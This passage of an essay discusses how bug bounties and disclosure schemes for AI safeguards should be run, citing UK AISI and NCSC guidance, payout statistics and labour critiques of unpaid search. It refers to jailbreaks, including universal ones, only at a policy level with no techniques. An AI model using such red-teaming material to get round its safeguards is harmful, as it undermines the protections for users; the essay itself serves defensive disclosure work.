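*From bugs to bypasses*, a joint post by UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, is about adapting software disclosure methods to AI safeguards. It covers safeguards including both refusal training and separate tools such as classifiers, according to a passage quoted in Parsons (2026), *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*. The post's principles apply to both paid and unpaid programmes.

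Infosecurity Magazine lists the main requirements for these schemes. The scope should show participants what counts as success. Developers should review their safeguards and address the weaknesses they find before launch. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each report a unique ID and providing tools to copy and share what happened.

The earlier arithmetic also supports these principles. A clear scope helps a searcher judge whether the chance of payment is above 40%. An internal review keeps the developer from paying $10,000 for something its own staff could have found in an afternoon. With an ID, a triager can open the exact conversation instead of trying to recreate it.

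The agencies mainly warn companies to have basic security and reporting processes in place first, as Professional Security also reports. Their starting point is the NCSC's disclosure toolkit. A company can check whether it is ready by taking the last ten security reports it received and asking who handled each one and what changed as a result. If nobody knows, a bounty will only add to the backlog.

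The NCSC gives much the same advice about using AI to look for software flaws. According to Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*, organisations should first ask what they want to achieve, and they still need patching, a record of their systems and human experts.

The principles draw on the institute's work as a contest judge, its own tests of safeguards and NCSC research. That experience is relevant, but it does not show that programmes which follow the principles get better results. The agencies also leave open how developers should work together when one attack succeeds against several models. *Policy Pulse* treats universal jailbreaks as a problem for companies to coordinate on rather than as one vendor's bug. A bounty run by a single developer does little about this unless its rules let finders warn other developers.

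### The case against unpaid search

Labour critics object that bounties and contests obtain skilled work without paying for most of it. Supporters of contests see this as an advantage for the sponsor. The benefits Terwiesch and Xu list include paying only for successes, which shifts the risk of failure to the people doing the work, and "wage-rate arbitrage", which means buying work where pay is lower.

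Rethink Priorities reports that fewer than 1% of the accounts registered on HackerOne had ever earned a cash reward. Companies paid out $57 million in 2021, an average of $57 for each of the million registered users, while the 22 most successful hackers had each earned more than $1 million over their careers. These averages understate what active searchers earn, because many people open an account and never search. Pay per hour is a fairer measure, and Anthropic's bounty on its prototype safeguard paid about $20 per estimated hour of searching. Many participants must have earned nothing.

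Unpaid search favours people with another income. Its defenders usually point out, fairly, that nobody has to take part. HackerOne's surveys have repeatedly found that users care more about learning new skills than about money, and a bounty can help someone without formal qualifications prove their ability. But these benefits don't cover living expenses, so organisers also lose people whose knowledge would help them. For example, a nurse who would notice a medical AI assistant's dangerous advice may be unable to spend 80 hours searching without guaranteed pay.

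CREST's *Bug Bounties* (2018), which covers ordinary software, found evidence of both good and bad practice in bounty programmes. Its criticisms are a good reason for AI developers to hire testers when they need assurance that someone has examined every part of a system, because bounty participants have no obligation to examine the tedious parts.

A developer can also pay bounty participants for their time, even if they find nothing. With $100,000, it could pay 100 vetted people $500 each for ten documented hours and still offer five rewards of $10,000. It could offer fewer rewards this way, but it would learn where people looked and what they tried, so a bounty that turned up no flaws would be far more informative. Some people might log in and do very little just to collect the fee, so someone would have to check the records.

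Paying every participant in an open bounty is impractical, but the organiser can at least publish how many reports it accepts and the median reward. People can then estimate their chances of being paid before they start work.

### When to offer no reward

Some companies should not offer rewards, or not yet. A company with one engineer and a backlog of unfixed security reports should spend its money on fixing them. The same applies to a developer that knows about a flaw and has no plan to fix it. A bounty would mostly bring in more reports of that flaw, so publishing a warning would be more useful.

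A reward is also wrong when producing the evidence is harmful. Nobody should pay the public to make an image model produce sexual pictures of children, or to make an agent break into a real company's computers. If someone has to test for such failures, contracted specialists with legal authority should do it, and they should test agents in an isolated environment.

A scheme makes little sense if no result could change what the developer does. If the developer will release the model on a fixed date whatever testers report, $100,000 in prizes would buy only publicity. Rice told Rethink Priorities that too many organisations treat bounties as a complete solution, when they work better as one layer near the end of a security process.

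All of these companies still need a disclosure channel and someone to answer the messages.
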